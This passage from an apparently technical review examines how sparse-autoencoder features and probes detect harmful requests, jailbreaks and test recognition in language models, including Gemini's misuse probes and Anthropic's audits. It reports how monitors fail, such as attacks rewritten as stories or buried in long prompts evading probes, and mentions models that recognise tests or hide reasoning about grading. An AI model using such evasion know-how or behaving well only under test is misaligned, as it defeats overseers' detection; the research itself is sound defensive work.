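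One feature in the smaller Gemma 3 model was active on a text about Jane, who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away. The text announces each step in the first person ("I need to examine the provided numbers"). The feature was inactive on a paraphrase that subtracted 4 from 7 without the announcements, but active on an account of somebody stocking a break room "effectively" and "thoroughly". Gemini's explanation was that the feature responds to a first-person template with certain adverbs and words such as "first" and "next". Another feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text, including instructions for packing china.

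None of the 248 features tested in the main models met all the requirements, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. None of the 117 features from three other models met all the requirements either. The 248 were a sample of the 364 context-dependent candidates, so a few of the others might have passed, but the result makes it unlikely that many would have.

Few features needed as many as 50 attempts in each direction to fail. Of the 153 for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% failed within two, which means that at least three of no more than ten attempts succeeded in each direction. Allowing 50 may still seem too harsh, because a feature that was right on 90% of these texts would make about five errors of each kind, enough to fail. Error rates would probably be lower on ordinary text, since these texts were written to fool the feature.

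A more serious problem is that some paraphrases may have lost the reasoning. The sticker paraphrase kept it, but in another case a writer thinks through which areas of AI have advanced lately, and the paraphrase simply states that generative AI is advancing quickly. If reasoning means working something out, the feature's inactivity on that paraphrase may have been correct. Some of the false positives are also debatable, since planning how to pack china in stages involves a little reasoning. Gemini both wrote the texts and made the final classification, so the result would be more convincing if a human checked whether each text contained reasoning.

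Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. Neither this conclusion nor their theorem rules out that SAEs represent reasoning in some other way. They advise the same caution with other behaviours, including refusal, because features that predict refusals can also correlate with particular refusal phrases. Researchers could run the same two tests on a feature for harmful requests, first inserting its top tokens into harmless text to see whether the feature activates, then rewriting harmful requests in mild language to see whether it stays active.

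### Same meaning in a different form

A small study posted on LessWrong, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, compared single features with the full set of activations. Its author wrote 688 texts in 241 matched groups with the help of a language model. One subtraction, for example, appeared as "8-3", "eight minus three" and "three less than eight". The author ran the texts through GPT-2 Small and the much larger Gemma 2 9B, using publicly available SAEs for several layers of each.

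The study looked for specialist features, which reach an activation of at least 5 on many texts of one form but on few texts about other topics. When a feature was scored for mathematical symbols, the comparison texts excluded the same mathematics in words, so a feature for subtraction in any form could have scored highly on all three versions. The lack of overlap is informative because the scoring did not guarantee it.

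For each pair of forms, the author compared the two lists of top five specialists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists with one feature in common score 1/9, or 0.11, and two lists with two in common score 0.25. The average was 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.18 in Gemma, so a typical pair had one or two specialists in common. About a third of the pairs had none.

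The full set of activations gave a different result. The author combined all the feature activations for each text into one vector and measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they share no active features. In GPT-2, texts on the same topic in different forms had an average similarity of 0.50, against 0.14 for texts on different topics. Gemma's figures were 0.83 and 0.70 in one part of the post and 0.93 and 0.80 in another, a gap of 0.13 in both cases. In a permutation test, the grouping by topic was very unlikely to be due to chance in both models, but in Gemma the grouping appeared only at the final layer.

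The author concludes that single features follow syntax while the whole profile follows meaning. The data don't fully support the claim about meaning. Three of the seven topics ("social", "formal" and "conversational") are mostly styles of writing, and another consists of text in foreign languages, so similarity within a topic is partly similarity of style. The comparison also concerns broad categories, so it doesn't show that "8-3" is closer to "eight minus three" than to some other sum.

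Even a profile that perfectly followed topic could miss the user's aim, because a request to make a poison and a request to treat poisoning are on nearly the same topic. The study covers only two models and uses an activation threshold that its author calls somewhat arbitrary. It is best read as a reason to test groups of features, and it does not establish whether such groups separate intents.

### Features that miss texts of their own kind

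Researchers who interpret a feature only from the texts that activate it learn nothing about the texts it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples. They give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it is active on only some harmful requests, researchers who study it learn how the model handles those requests, but not how it handles harmful requests in general.

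To measure a feature's sensitivity, GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 short passages on which the feature was active and asked to write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the feature was also active. The prompt did not describe the feature, because a description can be too broad, and that error would lower the feature's measured sensitivity.

When the method was applied to an SAE with about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features scored well. However, of the 1,347 features with very good automatic descriptions, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Each score rests on ten passages, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less, but almost none would score 0.2 or less. The 23 features are therefore much firmer evidence that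 a feature can be easy to interpret and still fail to activate on most texts of its kind.

To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed human judges a feature's examples together with one more passage, without revealing where it came from. The judges called 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. The features therefore did not activate on passages that people could hardly tell from the ones that activated them.

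Average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew, across seven SAE designs. Absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broad feature's cases, would produce such a decline. Initial filters also excluded many features from the measurements. In the SAE with 1 million features, 79% were excluded because they were too rarely active or stopped responding when the researchers shortened the text. Tian and colleagues note that the filters may favour simpler features.

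Low sensitivity counts against a feature as a detector of intent, but high sensitivity is only weak evidence in its favour, because GPT-4.1-mini imitates the wording of the examples as well as their meaning. If all the examples contain "how do I make" followed by a weapon, the new passages probably will too, and a feature that responds to that phrase will score high. A feature could therefore have a sensitivity close to 1 and still be inactive on every harmful request in mild language. The paraphrases of Ma and colleagues are a stricter test because Ma and colleagues deliberately changed the form.

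### Language as a surface cue

Translation changes nearly every word of a request but not the user's intent, so language is a surface cue that researchers can vary on its own. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) translated ethically doubtful questions about technology from English into seven other languages. They gave the questions to versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had other language models judge whether each answer was harmful.

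All the questions were potentially harmful, so the labels describe the model's answers, not the users' aims. For each language and layer, Upadhyaya and Sikdar selected the five SAE features whose activations at the end of the prompt best predicted a harmful answer, and the five that best predicted a harmless one. They also selected the five that best identified the language. To compare two sets, they matched each feature's decoder direction with the closest one in the other set and averaged the cosine similarities.

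In the last third of the layers, the similarity between harm features and language features averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, while random directions in spaces of this size would have a similarity of about 0.02. For Hindi in Qwen it was 0.57, even though the two sets shared few features. So a harm feature and a language feature can be separate entries in the dictionary and still point in similar directions. In Gemma's late layers, similarities were mostly around 0.1, so this entanglement is not a general property of safety features.

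Harm features also differed between languages. In the late layers, English shared almost none of its top five features with any other language in Llama and Gemma, and few in Qwen. By contrast, Indonesian and Vietnamese in Qwen had a Jaccard similarity of 0.60 for features that predict harmless answers. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but the features predicted harmful answers best in the late layers. Choosing harm features only from English, and only from the layers where they predict best, could therefore yield features that are of little use for Hindi.

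The short lists may exaggerate the differences between languages. If 50 features predict harmful answers almost equally well, small differences in translation will put different ones in the top five for each language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar acknowledge that five features are a coarse approximation. A more direct test would measure how well the English features predict harmful answers to the Hindi versions of the same questions.

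Altering the features gives some evidence that the overlap is real. In one experiment, researchers switched off the Vietnamese harmless features and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of the output in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, where the two languages' features were very similar, but by less than one point in Llama, where they had little in common.

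### Features for recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters for judging a model's intent because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Test questions often have obvious surface cues, such as numbered options, formal wording or a standard layout, so a feature that seems to represent being tested may only represent the multiple-choice format.

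Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for such a feature in a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters. They compared SAE features with the direction of a linear probe that separates test prompts from deployment prompts (those from ordinary use). No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with this direction. In a space of this size, the closest of 16,000 random directions would typically reach about 0.11, so the best feature was closer than chance would predict but far from a match.

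They also ranked features by the difference in average activation between the two kinds of prompt, and examined their associated tokens. Most of the features with large differences concerned formatting. Among the features closest to the probe's direction, those on the test side corresponded to digits and capital letters, and those on the deployment side to fragments of other scripts.

A dataset that varies format and context separately shows the problem. Its prompts are written either like a benchmark (a standard test set) or casually, and each format occurs in both testing and deployment contexts. The deployment prompts come in two versions per format. The table gives the average activation of two features that seemed to indicate testing.

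| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, test | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark format, deployment | 1.0 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 1.7 |
| Casual format, test | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Casual format, deployment | 46.6 and 13.8 | 1.1 and 1.0 |

Feature 547's activation depends mostly on the format of the prompt. Over the whole dataset, it averages 23.1 on test prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts, but this difference is weak evidence of whether the model recognises a test. The feature is nearly inactive on every kind of benchmark prompt, and on casual prompts it is about as active for tests as for one of the two deployment versions. Nayan and colleagues describe it as responding to the scaffolding of questions and answers, which is hard to reconcile with its low activation on benchmark prompts.

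Feature 15800 is the only one of these features that Nayan and colleagues could interpret. Its top tokens include words for "statement" in several languages. It is active on tests in benchmark format but not on deployment prompts in the same format, so format alone cannot explain its activity. It is also inactive on casual tests, so it doesn't represent testing in general. It may respond to a particular kind of test item, such as one that asks whether a statement is true.

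Nayan and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. It covers one very small model, and a larger model might have a clearer feature. The crossed design is still a useful template for tests of intent. A feature for harmful requests would need to activate strongly on harmful requests and weakly on harmless ones, whether or not they contain alarming words.

### Steadier features and groups of features

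One response to these failures is to change how the SAE is trained. Temporal SAEs reward some features for having similar activations on neighbouring tokens, because the meaning of a passage usually lasts longer than any single word. A feature for the subject of a paragraph would do well under this training, while a feature for the word "wait" would do badly because it is active on one token and inactive on the next. This addresses the kind of cue that Ma and colleagues inserted. It also works against their dimensionality argument's prediction that ordinary SAEs are biased towards compact cues.

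But some surface cues are as stable as any intent. A request may stay in Hindi throughout, a benchmark question keeps its format, and a writer may plan in the first person for a whole page. Rewarding stability could strengthen features for language, format or style as well as features for meaning. An intent may also be unstable in the activations, for instance if a harmful aim becomes clear only in the last few words of a request. Temporal SAEs therefore need to pass the same tests as other SAEs, using insertions, paraphrases and crossed designs, even if their activations are smoother or their labels are better.

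The other response is to stop expecting one feature to represent an intent. The weak alignments that Nayan and colleagues found are consistent with an intent being spread across several features. If the features were at right angles to each other and each had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the probe's direction, it would take 25 of them to reconstruct that direction. Part of the mismatch may come from the probe, though. On the prompts that vary format and context separately, probes for this model reached an AUROC of 0.75 at the best layer but averaged 0.46 over all layers.

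A group of features can identify a user's aim well even when each feature does so poorly. Suppose 25 features each match the user's aim on 60% of requests, and their errors are independent. Each would look useless if tested alone, but a majority vote would be right about 85% of the time. If all 25 make their errors on the same requests, for example because they all respond to the same alarming words, the vote is no better than a single feature. Researchers can distinguish these two situations by scoring the whole group on a set of conflict cases, but not by testing features one at a time.

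Someone also has to choose the features in the group and their weights. The usual method is to fit a classifier to labelled examples, which produces a linear probe on SAE features instead of raw activations. Using labels brings back the problem that SAE training avoided, because the classifier can rely on features for alarming words even if the dictionary also contains features for the user's aim.

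## Detectors on unfamiliar data and in deployed systems

In 2025, two groups tested linear probes on unfamiliar data, and in both studies probes on raw activations generally did better than probes on SAE features. Both kinds of probe need the same labels, but an SAE probe usually uses only a few features. The groups were testing whether SAE probes might therefore lose less accuracy on unfamiliar data, since a probe with fewer inputs has fewer chances to learn an accidental pattern in its training data.

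### Harmful requests in new disguises

In work at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect a user's harmful intent (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). They used a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters, with harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The probes in *False Sense of Security* were trained on similar pairings and mostly learned the format of the prompts.

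The DeepMind team took two precautions against this. First, they inspected the SAE features that best separated the two collections. A feature that responds to question marks was among the best, because only Alpaca contained questions, so they evened out the formatting. Second, they added conflict cases to the training data. Some were harmful prompts with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get past a model's safety training. Others placed harmful text inside a harmless task, such as counting its words, and the team labelled these as harmless.

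The shifted test set drew on other sources, including AdvBench and the harmless but toxic-looking prompts of OR-Bench. It used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks: repeating the text in capitals and listing synonyms for its key words. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 shifted ones.

A dense probe (a linear probe on the full activation) reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new examples from the same sources, but did distinctly worse on the shifted set. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

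The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. The reconstruction contains everything the SAE keeps, so any loss in accuracy comes from what the SAE drops. This probe's AUROC was 0.002 below that of the ordinary dense probe on familiar test data, but 0.048 below on the shifted set. The SAE had therefore dropped information that mattered more on the shifted set. This pattern would follow from Ma and colleagues' dimensionality argument if harmful intent is more spread out than its cues. It would also appear if the SAEs had been trained on too little text resembling jailbreaks.

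The dense probe's near-perfect score is surprising because other harmfulness probes have failed. The conflict cases in the training data are a likely reason, because they stop harmful wording from predicting the label. The test is limited, though, because its disguises are fixed templates and the study has no text-only baseline. A single AUROC for the whole shifted set also doesn't show how many errors a fixed threshold would produce on the hardest prompts. Some labels are also debatable, since a user who asks for synonyms of the key words in a harmful request may be looking for a way around a filter.

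### Scarce, unbalanced, noisy and shifted data

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison on 113 classification tasks. Few of the tasks concern intent, and the rest include recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison therefore shows how well SAE features support classification in general. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, with a partial repeat on Llama 3.1 8B.

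To build an SAE probe for each task, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers on raw activations. For most conditions, they tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve test results for a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. Adding an option can make test results worse, because a method may get the best validation score by luck.

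With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder:

| Condition | Range tested | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95% positive examples | no meaningful gain |
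| Noisy labels | up to half the labels flipped | no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with altered test texts | often worse than logistic regression |

A good set of ready-made features should help most when data is scarce, so this result weakens the case for using SAEs to reduce the need for labeled data. The evidence on shifted data is more limited because it comes from only eight tasks, with 300 test examples each.

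In one of the shifted tasks, a probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then tested on sentences in another language. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for a task about whether a passage answers a question. Irrelevant features therefore account for part of the drop in performance. Someone who reads the feature descriptions can remove the irrelevant ones, which is impossible with the raw entries of an activation.

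These results reversed an earlier suggestion by two of the same researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, that probing might be a real use for SAEs. They had made it in a post first titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, and later added that the new results were "substantially more negative". SAE probes had improved when they combined features from many tokens instead of reading only the last one, but most of that advantage disappeared against a dense probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

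Other groups have reported good classification results with SAE features. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), these results need not contradict the negative findings, because the studies differ in the tokens they use, the features they select and the baselines they compare against. For instance, Gallifant and colleagues varied how they pooled SAE features but took their neural baseline from the last token only. The survey warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because many other choices also differ.

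Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues on its page about using SAE probes to detect personal data that recent evaluations may underestimate SAEs in real use, because they mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift. This is only partly fair to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested noisy labels and shifted data. Also, whether a text contains personal data depends on the text itself, so detecting it would not show that SAE features separate a user's intent from the wording.

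### Why sparse features did not help

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected harmful intent to be a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own feature. They suspect this failed for a mixture of reasons. The labels may not correspond to any simple combination, and the SAE may have missed some of the necessary directions. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as the real signal, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the signal.

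In a comment on the DeepMind post, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks argues that the experiment does not test SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not yield sparse probes that generalise better than dense ones. He thinks it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classification. He would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which to include. The pruning experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues comes close, but a language model selected the features, and the gains were small.

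In a reply, the DeepMind side concedes that probing alone would not justify a large change of mind. But people want to detect harmful intent, and the size of the gap suggests that the SAEs did not find the right concept. According to the DeepMind post, a separate Apollo Research study also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, so the problem may extend to the model's own intent.

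Another commenter points out that a model could have a clean internal concept that overlaps with harmful intent in 98% of cases but doesn't match the benchmark's definition. An SAE feature for this concept would be an imperfect detector of harmful intent as the benchmark defines it, but it might predict the model's refusals better than a dense probe does. The experiments compared the methods only on the benchmark's labels, so they cannot rule this out.

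Better reconstruction may not fix the problem either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up post on the 113-task study, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to practical usefulness. Delisle and Tan cite a finding by Saraswatula and Klindt that rescaling activations so that every direction has equal variance made SAE features better for probing but made reconstructions worse.

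### New combinations of familiar concepts

A jailbreak often combines elements that appeared only separately in a detector's training data, such as a harmful aim and a fictional setting. Handling such combinations is called compositional generalisation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs can both fail at it, even when the model stores every concept along a fixed direction.

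For example, a model might store three concepts in activations with only two entries. A harmful aim has the direction (1, 0), technical vocabulary (0, 1), and a fictional setting (−0.6, −0.8). Each concept is present to a degree between 0 and 1, and at most two are present at once. A request counts as harmful if its harmful aim has a degree above 0.5. The training data pair a harmful aim with technical vocabulary, and technical vocabulary with a fictional setting, but never a harmful aim with a fictional setting.

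A probe that flags a request when the first entry is above 0.5 makes no mistakes on these data, because the first entry equals the degree of the harmful aim when there is no fiction and is zero or negative when there is. If a user puts a harmful request into a story, with both concepts at degree 1, the activation is (1, 0) + (−0.6, −0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), and the probe misses it. If the degrees are spread evenly, the probe misses 58% of the harmful requests that involve fiction. No other linear probe classifies both groups correctly, because each unit of fiction lowers the first entry by 0.6, so the correct cut-off depends on how much fiction there is.

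Sparse coding avoids this error by solving a small optimisation problem for each activation, finding a few concepts and amounts that add up to it. With at most two concepts and no negative amounts, the only way to build (0.4, −0.8) is to add one unit of harmful aim and one of fiction. This works for new combinations as long as the three directions are known. An SAE's encoder replaces the optimisation with one fixed formula, fitted to the combinations in its training data.

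Reading concepts linearly can require activations with many more entries than sparse coding does. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that sparse coding needs about 920 entries, while linear readouts need about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000. The formulas behind these estimates leave out constant factors, so they show how the two requirements scale but do not set exact limits for a given model.

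Researchers tested sparse coding and a linear probe on artificial data with known directions, withholding some combinations of concepts from training. When sparse coding was given the true directions, it classified about 97% of the withheld combinations correctly, with 50 to 10,000 concepts. When it learned the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With more concepts, it did worse than the probe because it no longer learned the right directions.

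SAEs had the same difficulty. Many of their decoder directions were far from the true ones, and replacing the encoder with sparse coding on those directions hardly helped. In a test with 100 concepts, extra training data helped the sparse coding method but did not fix the SAEs' problem. The title's advice to stop probing is therefore premature for large models, where learning the right directions is still unsolved.

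On real activations, sparse coding, linear probes and SAEs perform almost equally well. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. On a small Pythia model, the SAE and the probe tied at 92.2%. These results again show no advantage for SAEs over linear probes, but they do not test compositional generalisation, since no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. In the DeepMind study, the dense probe handled new pairings of harmful text and disguises almost perfectly, so failures like the one in the example are possible but not inevitable.

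### Probes in Gemini's safeguards

Detection is harder in deployed systems because real prompts vary more than those in test sets and false alarms annoy legitimate users. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the findings when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini.

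The study tested detectors on harmless text with alarming content. Security experts collected benign questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. The training data also included questions of this kind. The table gives error rates for two linear probes, the nonlinear probe that the researchers selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request. One linear probe averages its token scores, and the other takes the highest value of a moving average.

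| Test set | Linear, average | Linear, moving average | Selected probe | Prompted Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Benign security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Benign security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long benign prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | |
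| Short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe flags benign security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, so security content still raises its score even when the user means no harm. It flagged fewer of these questions than Flash did. Judging from the percentages, there were apparently only 149 such questions and 61 benign conversations, so differences of a few points may be chance. The researchers also chose to accept some of these errors when they set the threshold, by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as 25 times as bad as one on a security question.

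For the stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a narrative around each attack, and an automatic check confirmed that the model's answer would still be harmful. These stories are similar to the coded requests that XSTest cannot test. The selected probe missed 8.6% of the short attacks but 42.5% of the stories. Prompted Flash also did worse on the stories, but by a smaller margin. The probe's training data included look-alike questions but no attacks disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

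Long prompts show how text length can act as a surface cue. The long test prompts were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Averaging scores over so many tokens hides a short attack, which explains the 99.1% in the table. The maximum score, by contrast, tends to rise with length. One probe, whose threshold was set on short prompts, took the maximum for each of 20 sets of scores. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long benign prompts.

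The selected probe compromises between the two. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation. The probe then computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It handled long prompts well although it was trained only on short ones. Much of the improvement over the linear probes thus comes from how the probe combines tokens, so the improvement doesn't show that the activations contain a cleaner direction for intent.

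Even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. If 100 of every million requests were short attacks and the rest were ordinary coding requests, the selected probe would catch about 91 attacks and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe alone for clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. With 8% of requests passed to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the margins of error overlap.

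According to the DeepMind post, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE features slightly outperformed dense probes at detecting biology-related misuse when they took each feature's maximum over the prompt. Kramár and colleagues summarise two later Anthropic studies. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced the moving-average probe and combined probes with a language model, which kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used activations from every layer to detect jailbreaks. The summaries don't give error rates or results on harmless look-alikes. The moving-average probe's 75.4% false alarms in the table come from Google's data and threshold, so they are a poor guide to how Anthropic's own safeguards perform.

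### Audits before release

An auditor who examines a model before its release often doesn't know which problem to look for, and so may have no labels for training a probe. SAEs can suggest hypotheses, as they did when the DeepMind team found the question-mark feature. But simpler methods sometimes work as well. Marks recalls an auditing exercise in which SAE-based techniques seemed the best available until searching by meaning proved a good alternative. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also expose accidental patterns in datasets.

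Anthropic has also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models. One receives an activation and generates a description of it, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

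During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user whose message mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, on flimsy evidence, that the user was a native Russian speaker. They mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions led the auditors to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, NLA descriptions included reasoning about grading that the model had not written down.

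Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, which concerns what the model believes, not what it aims to do. The descriptions mentioned being tested more often on evaluation transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Nobody can measure an error rate, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Descriptions that only reflected the format of a test could show the same pattern, since making prompts more realistic also changes their format. The closest equivalent to harmless text with alarming words would be a real user's request that looks like a benchmark question. If the NLA described that request as a test, auditors would still have to find out whether the NLA or the model was wrong.

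The descriptions can also contain false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the theme of the text, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. A correct theme is not enough to determine intent, and the first stage of training adds to this concern because it teaches the NLA to summarise the text that produced the activation. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as leads and check them by other means, such as changing the prompt or inspecting the training data.

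### Labels, training and cost per query

| Method | Labels | Main training cost | Cost for a new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | hundreds to thousands of examples | a small classifier | a few operations on activations the model has already computed |
| Probe on SAE features | the same | an SAE, then a small classifier | slightly more |
| Sparse coding | the same for classification | learning the directions | many optimisation steps per activation |
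| Prompted language model | none for training | none | another run of a language model |
| NLA | none | joint training of two language models | a written description per activation |

Probes are cheap to run on every incoming request, which is where companies most need low costs. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language-model classifier. Combining a probe with Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash alone and gave a lower error. However, including very long prompts in training made it 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory.

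An SAE probe that uses only a few features needs little more compute per query than a linear probe. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, so a linear probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token. Computing 20 features of a JumpReLU SAE takes about 72,000, which is still tiny compared with running the model. Training the SAE takes more compute. Auditors can reuse the same SAE for many questions, but a company that wants a single detector for harmful requests gains little from it, since it needs labelled examples anyway.

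None of the deployments and audits described here used susceptibilities. Estimating them requires sampling, which takes so much compute that they are poorly suited to scoring every request. They might suit audits like the one that uncovered the faulty translations, where the cause was in the training data.

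## Interventions on activations

A detector can be accurate even if the model does not use the information the detector relies on, so researchers also change the activations and observe the model's behaviour. Even a successful intervention does not show whether it changed an intent or a surface cue.

### Three ways to change an activation

Ablation removes a component from an activation. To ablate a direction *v* of length 1, a researcher replaces the activation *h* with *h* − (*v·h*)·*v*, which has no component along *v*. To ablate an SAE feature, the researcher subtracts the feature's activation times its decoder direction. If the model's behaviour changes, the model was relying on the removed component. The information may still matter even if the behaviour stays the same, because the rest of the activation may contain a copy of it.

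Steering instead adds a direction *v* to the activation *h*, giving *h* + α·*v*, where α is the strength. Researchers can also clamp an SAE feature by fixing its activation at a chosen value and leaving everything else alone. If behaviour changes, this shows that the direction is enough to produce the change at that strength, although a large α can push activations far outside their normal range.

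Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with a request about building a bomb and the same request about a cake. If copying an activation changes whether the model refuses, that activation contains something that matters for refusal. But the two requests differ in both a word and the user's aim, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

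The earlier example with two activation entries, ±1 for the user's aim and ±3 for an alarming word, shows how interventions can mislead researchers. Suppose the model refuses whenever the second entry is positive and ignores the first. The least-squares probe has the direction (1, 0) and predicts the aim perfectly, but steering along it never changes whether the model refuses. The difference of means has the direction (2, 4.8). Adding 0.7 times this direction to a harmless request without an alarming word, (−1, −3), gives (0.4, 0.36), and the model refuses. The change in the second entry causes this refusal, so a researcher would be wrong to attribute it to the model's representation of the user's aim.

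### Which parts of a truth probe matter

Tiwari and colleagues split a probe into components to see which ones affect behaviour. They told a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to factual statements. The probe's direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the model uses some of what the probe detects.

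Apart from a constant and the SAE's reconstruction error, the probe's score *w·h* is the sum of *zᵢ*·(*w·dᵢ*) over all SAE features, where *zᵢ* is a feature's activation and *dᵢ* its decoder direction. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of *w·dᵢ*, which measures alignment with the probe. They also ranked them by gradient, which is how much a small change in a feature's activation would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 200 features from each ranking had only 22 in common, though chance would give about 2.

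They then ablated sets of 16 features and measured how many answers changed and how far the probe's score moved relative to its usual size.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
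| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Alignment alone is a poor guide because it ignores whether a feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0 adds nothing to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 10 adds 3. Taking activation into account nearly tripled the effect on the answers, so the probe does contain useful information about what drives the model, but extracting it requires the activations as well as the probe's weights.

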